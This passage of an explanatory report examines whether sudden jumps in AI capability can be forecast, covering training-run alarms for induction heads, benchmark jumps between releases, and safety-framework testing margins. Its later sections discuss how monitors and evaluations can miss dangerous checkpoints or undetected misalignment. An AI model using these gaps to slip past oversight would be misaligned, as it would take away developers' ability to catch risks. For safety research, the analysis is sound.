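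Billa's results can't show whether RankMe distinguishes abilities a network will learn from ones it won't. RankMe fell on all eight tasks in all six sizes of transformer, and the networks eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size. Predicting success every time would therefore have been right in nearly all of those cases.

### Predictions from the training settings

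Some jumps may be predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when language models form induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences. They fitted a formula for the number of updates this takes:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in each update and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the number of texts reduces this to about 2,200.

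Predicted and observed timings, in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of that correlation is automatic, because both figures include the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In each of six settings, three random seeds gave similar timings. Model size made no significant difference.

This prediction can be made before the run starts, since it needs no data from the run. But it gives the same time for every run with the same settings, and it doesn't predict whether induction heads will form at all. None formed when the texts were 16 tokens or shorter.

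Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a matching pattern in five public Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, all trained with the same batch size and text length. After 1.07 billion tokens, the models could barely continue a repeated sequence, but at the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion, they did it well. Because there was no checkpoint in between, the models may have jumped up to a billion tokens apart. With only one run per model, it is also impossible to tell whether differences between runs with identical settings can be predicted.

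### A separate forecast for each run

To study those differences, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with many repeated sequences, varying only the seed. Howe recorded a jump when a network's advantage on repeated sequences was at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the right tokens about 7.4 times as probable. The jumps occurred between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

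Howe's forecaster checks for the attention head that gives each token a record of the one before it, which an induction head needs to work. When a score for this head reaches 0.10, the forecaster raises an alarm and predicts a jump 825 to 1,125 steps later.

Howe set the width of this range with split conformal prediction, a method that uses the errors in one set of runs to choose a range that should cover a given share of new runs. Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set the range, aiming for 90% coverage, and it covered all of the other 15. The 300-step range is much narrower than the full 1,750-step spread that someone who knew only the settings would have had to allow for.

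The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the jump. The networks formed the early head in almost exactly the same order as they jumped (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on training loss matched the order equally well when Howe chose its threshold in hindsight, but its median lead was only 50 steps. An alarm can therefore have a high correlation even if it only goes off as the jump happens.

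To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not acquire the ability, ten on a language without repetition and five with only one layer. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

Howe then fixed the rule and published it before training new networks to test it, a practice called pre-registration. In one test, the networks were wider and the language had less repetition, and the predicted range covered all ten jumps. In another, Howe used a new language, and the range covered nine of ten. Each test also included three networks that could not make the jump, and the rule gave no false alarms for these. This is much stronger evidence than a threshold chosen after the results are known would provide, although Howe published the rules in a personal code repository rather than registering them with a third party.

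Howe also designed a language to make the rule fail, in which a record of the previous token was useful even to a network that could not form induction heads. The alarm went off falsely in all ten such networks. A stricter alarm, which also required the network's copying to have begun to improve, did not go off in any of them. In ten other networks that did make the jump, the stricter alarm went off a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

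Predictions that assumed a fixed gap between alarm and jump failed when the pace of learning changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap about 2.3 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the jump. Howe therefore switched to a proportional rule, which predicts a jump between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. In a third pre-registered test, at a new learning rate, all five jumps fell within the predicted range.

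The new rule works over a wider range of settings, but its forecasts are much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,200, the predicted range now runs from about step 5,770 to 7,070. This 1,300-step range is not much narrower than the 1,750-step spread among the original 30 runs. Five successes are also compatible with a true coverage as low as about 55%.

### Warnings of unforeseen abilities

Howe's forecaster can warn only of an ability that someone has already named and whose mechanism they partly understand. The other signals require different amounts of knowledge:

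| Signal | What an observer needs |
|---|---|
| Loss oscillations | The training loss |
| Curvature | The weights and batches of training data |
| Weight size | The weights, and a critical value measured in earlier runs |
| ILDR | Unseen examples of the task, with the right answers |
| RankMe | Examples of the task |
| Early attention head | The ability and part of its mechanism |

Researchers can't test for an ability they haven't foreseen, so they need a signal that requires no examples of the task, such as oscillations or curvature. But these signals don't identify what is about to change. This hardly mattered in the grokking experiments, because each network was learning one task and the researchers knew which improvement to expect. A large language model, however, learns many things at different times, and a measure of the whole network could blend them together, just as the overall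 loss can hide separate breakthroughs.

Howe tested a task-free signal of this kind in grokking networks. It used spectral measurements, which summarise how a network's activity or weights are spread over different directions, and needed no right answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a pre-registered confirmation it also went off in new runs that had learned the wrong structure and did not generalise. Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the experimental changes to training rather than the approach of a jump.

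Hennick and Corlouer (2026) also propose spectral warning signs, including one modelled on heat capacity in physics, and apply them to four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simple baselines. Their indicators may work, but the failure of Howe's signal shows why the indicators need those tests. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports lead times for another signal, in a network that learns from images, but acknowledges that they depend on thresholds chosen afterwards and a single run for each condition.

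One compromise is to monitor a long list of known skills and use the order in which they usually appear. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic came much later. A developer who sees the early skills appear could therefore guess which might come next.

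The same researchers predicted the learning curves of combined tasks, such as turning "write" into "WRITING", without using test scores for those tasks. They compared the model's internal activity on each task with its activity on other tasks whose learning curves they knew. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. They measured the activity only on prompts that the model already answered correctly, so the method can reconstruct how a model learned a task but can't warn of an ability that the model still lacks.

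### From small networks to frontier training

Most of these signals come from networks with a few million parameters or fewer, trained on tasks with clear right answers. Billa's Pythia result involves a much larger model, but the logical deduction test had only 26 questions. Aoyama and colleagues' formula covers models up to 7 billion parameters, but only for one component that forms very early in training.

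A developer training a frontier model usually has only one run at full scale, so it can't calibrate an alarm on 30 copies or measure false alarms in copies that lack the ability. Howe suggests training networks that cannot acquire an ability, by removing the relevant data or changing the design. A developer could do this with smaller models, but would still have to assume that the alarm behaves the same way at full scale.

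A monitor calibrated on one set of training runs can fail badly on another. Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor calibrated on their 7- to 9-billion-parameter models to a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration on the larger model, it missed 16%. Howe's grokking experiments had a similar problem without any change in model size. One forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but the warning time collapsed when Howe altered the training to hold the size of the weights fixed.

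Developers can fix sparse checkpoints by saving them more often. The harder problem is that, for most abilities of concern, nobody yet knows which early component to look for in them.

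## Warning of jumps between successive AI models

Outsiders rarely see the checkpoints of a frontier model. They test the model when its developer releases it, then wait for the next release. A rise in ability that the developer could have followed day by day may therefore look like a jump to everyone else.

Suppose an ability climbs from 10% to 90% over two weeks, and outsiders test it every eight weeks. If the climb is equally likely to start at any point between tests, the chance that a test falls within it is 2/8, or 25%. In the other 75% of cases, outsiders see 10% on one test and 90% on the next. Testing every two weeks would always catch an intermediate value, but on average only a week before the ability reached 90%.

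Real releases are less regular. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 twelve days later. The score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, rose from 45.3% to 65.5%. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) describes this as the largest jump Mercor had recorded between consecutive frontier releases. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the score also nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 16.1%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems can complete online freelance projects.

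Anthropic took longer than twelve days to make all that progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Fable 5 is the public version of a model called Mythos, which Anthropic had previewed to selected partners in late March. Some of the new ability had probably existed for at least ten weeks before the public could test it.

### A year of scores on one mathematics test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs the test. The best score was about 6% in July 2025 and 98% in September 2026. Those two figures alone look like a jump, but there are many scores in between. Epoch AI also corrected the problems in June 2026, so the scores belong to two series:

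| Date | Model | Original problems | Corrected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | about 75% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% |

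The first score comes from *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. On the original problems, the record then rose in steps of 2 to 12 points. Some of these steps are too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro set its record by a single problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score a margin of 6 points either way. Epoch AI also let models use ten times as many tokens from November 2025, so part of the early rise may come from easier test conditions.

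The largest step, to 31%, was less of a break than it looks. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 11 of them between them. OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring, but its model did better on the other 20 (50% against 18%). In March, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% and solved one problem that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

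Much of the apparent jump from 40% in April to 88% in June comes from the correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones, out of 50. If the original marking had made all 19 impossible to get right, no model could have scored much above 60% on the original set. The 40% is GPT-5.5 Pro's score in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies most of its scores from Epoch AI's data. The ordinary GPT-5.5, which is weaker on most tests, scored about 75% on the corrected set, so most of the difference between these two scores must come from the problems or the way the models were run.

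The record on this test climbed steeply over fourteen months, but there is no good evidence of a single large step. Someone who followed only one developer could easily have concluded that there was one. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had released three other Opus models in between, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come within 13 points of Fable 5's score.

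The test can't show further improvement, because another OpenAI model solved every problem at the end of September. Other tests are still too hard to give useful warning. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave models 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A model that scores close to zero might be one release away from success or many, so a test gives useful warning only while scores are in the middle.

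### Large steps on single tests, small steps on an index

Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because single tests usually stop being informative within one to three years. The index can compare models that took different tests if enough other models link those tests. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

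Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The model scored 174, beating the previous high of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain should take a little over four months, but this one took about two. The gain was also large by past standards, since only two new records from September 2024 to June 2026, by OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

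The uncertainty in the scores is almost as large as the step. Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% confidence interval from about 159 to 166. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) put Astra at 166 in September. Astra's score later changed by 3 points, although the model was the same. Fable 5.2 was probably ahead of the trend, but these figures can't show how far.

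A smooth index can also hide large steps in particular abilities. In Barry and Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored only 4 points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar environments. OpenAI ran Astra with two settings changed, which may account for some of the gap. On ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the same series, the score rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%, because Sol's score left little room for improvement.

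The index doesn't measure useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A jump on the index therefore needn't mean that people can do much more with the model.

### Predicting a later model from weaker ones

To forecast an ability before a model has it, researchers need some trace of it in weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) brought out such traces by giving small models extra training on a task. When they used more examples, even smaller models could do better than chance.

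Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs 10,000 examples to show a skill, one with 2 billion needs 1,000, and one with 4 billion needs 100. If the pattern continues, a model with about 8 billion parameters would need only ten. Snell and colleagues fitted a more careful version of this pattern and could sometimes predict success in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Like Howe's forecaster, the method works only for an ability that someone has already named.

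In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They reduced each model's test results to a few general scores and fitted S-curves that linked those scores to particular skills. The curves fit several skills that had seemed to emerge suddenly, and results from weaker models were enough to predict them.

The steeper such a curve is, the less warning it gives. Suppose a skill rises from 10% to 90% as the Epoch index goes from 165 to 175. At the usual pace this takes almost nine months, and several models will probably be released during the rise. Suppose instead that the same rise takes only 3 points, from 170 to 173. A model at 166 scores practically zero, a model at 169 scores about 2.5%, and the next release, at 174, scores over 97%. Forecasters' only warning would have been the 2.5% score, even though the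 curve is smooth.

Predictions of this kind often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks improved predictably in only 39% of cases. In some of the other 61%, performance was erratic or got worse rather than jumping suddenly. Still, a developer who relies on a forecast for one dangerous skill can't be sure that the skill will improve predictably.

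Human forecasters also underestimated AI scores on FrontierMath. Before Epoch AI corrected the problems, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. Astra passed 90% in September. The forecasters may have judged AI progress fairly well but failed to foresee the correction, since 90% was probably out of reach on the original problems.

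### Thresholds with room for surprise

AI companies' safety frameworks describe dangerous levels of ability and the precautions each level requires. Since developers test at intervals, they need a warning before a model reaches the danger level. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation, and set a target safety margin of six times.

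The margin has to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 120 units of effective compute, and tests are run at every fourfold increase in compute. With a sixfold margin, the alarm should go off in any model tested at 20 units or more. If a test at 19 units does not trigger it, the next test comes at 76, before the model becomes dangerous. With a threefold margin, the alarm starts at 40 units. A test at 39 would not trigger it, and the next would come at 156, after the model had become dangerous.

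This calculation assumes that a model at 76 units already shows some sign of the dangerous ability. If the ability is absent at 76 and complete at 120, the test finds nothing and the margin gives no protection.

Other early frameworks also tied tests to growth. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and a 2025 revision added alert thresholds to flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 revision has two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally after a warning.

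GPT-6 Astra suggests how such margins fare in practice. OpenAI judged that it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On a test that uses software flaws from the previous three months, the success rate rose from 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39.0% for Astra. If OpenAI had relied on this test alone, with an alarm at 10% and a danger level at 30%, a single release would have crossed both levels.

Other tests gave more warning. Sol had already scored 78.5% on an older set of software flaws and 55.9% on a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra scored 100% and 88.0% on the same two tests. A developer with tests of varied difficulty is more likely to have one where scores are neither near zero nor near the maximum when an ability starts to rise.

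### Would the tests catch a step change?

Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a step change in advance. Judging the current model correctly is much easier than predicting the next one, because a test can measure present ability accurately without showing how much that ability will change in one release.

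The evaluation organisation METR raised a related problem in October 2026, in its review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

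METR's reasoning makes jumps more important. Safeguards that kept the risk low might still do so for a more capable model, but if the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the reassurance lasts only until the next large rise in ability. Anthropic would have to notice that rise in time.

Anthropic could fairly reply that its models have so far mostly advanced in moderate steps, as the index shows, and that it can test them during training. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some warning, but it is weaker for a single dangerous skill, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the index changed so differently between the same two models.

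The precautions that developers use or propose depend on gradual change to different degrees:

| Precaution | Does it need gradual change? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from weaker models | Yes, because weaker models must show some trace of the ability |
| Alarm below the danger level | Yes, because the rise between two tests must be smaller than the margin |
| More frequent tests during training | Partly, because they catch a jump sooner but may still miss the rise itself |
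| Full tests before release | No, but they can't prevent harm during development |
| Limits on what a model may do or access | No, if the limits are in place before the jump and strong enough to hold afterwards |
| A wait before a model helps build its successor | No, but someone must recognise that the model is much stronger |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause.

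A wait would work even if an ability appeared without warning, because it comes after the jump. It would also stop one unexpected jump from leading immediately to another. At the trend of 14 index points a year, 60 to 90 days of progress is about 2 to 3.5 points, somewhat less than the step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2.

The plan still relies on measurement. Somebody has to decide which models count as much stronger, and a general index could miss a model that had improved sharply in only one dangerous skill. Evaluators then have to find any problem within the time allowed. Sixty days is long enough to repeat tests, try to draw out hidden abilities and let outsiders check the results, but if METR is right about the methods, more time with the same tests would not be enough.
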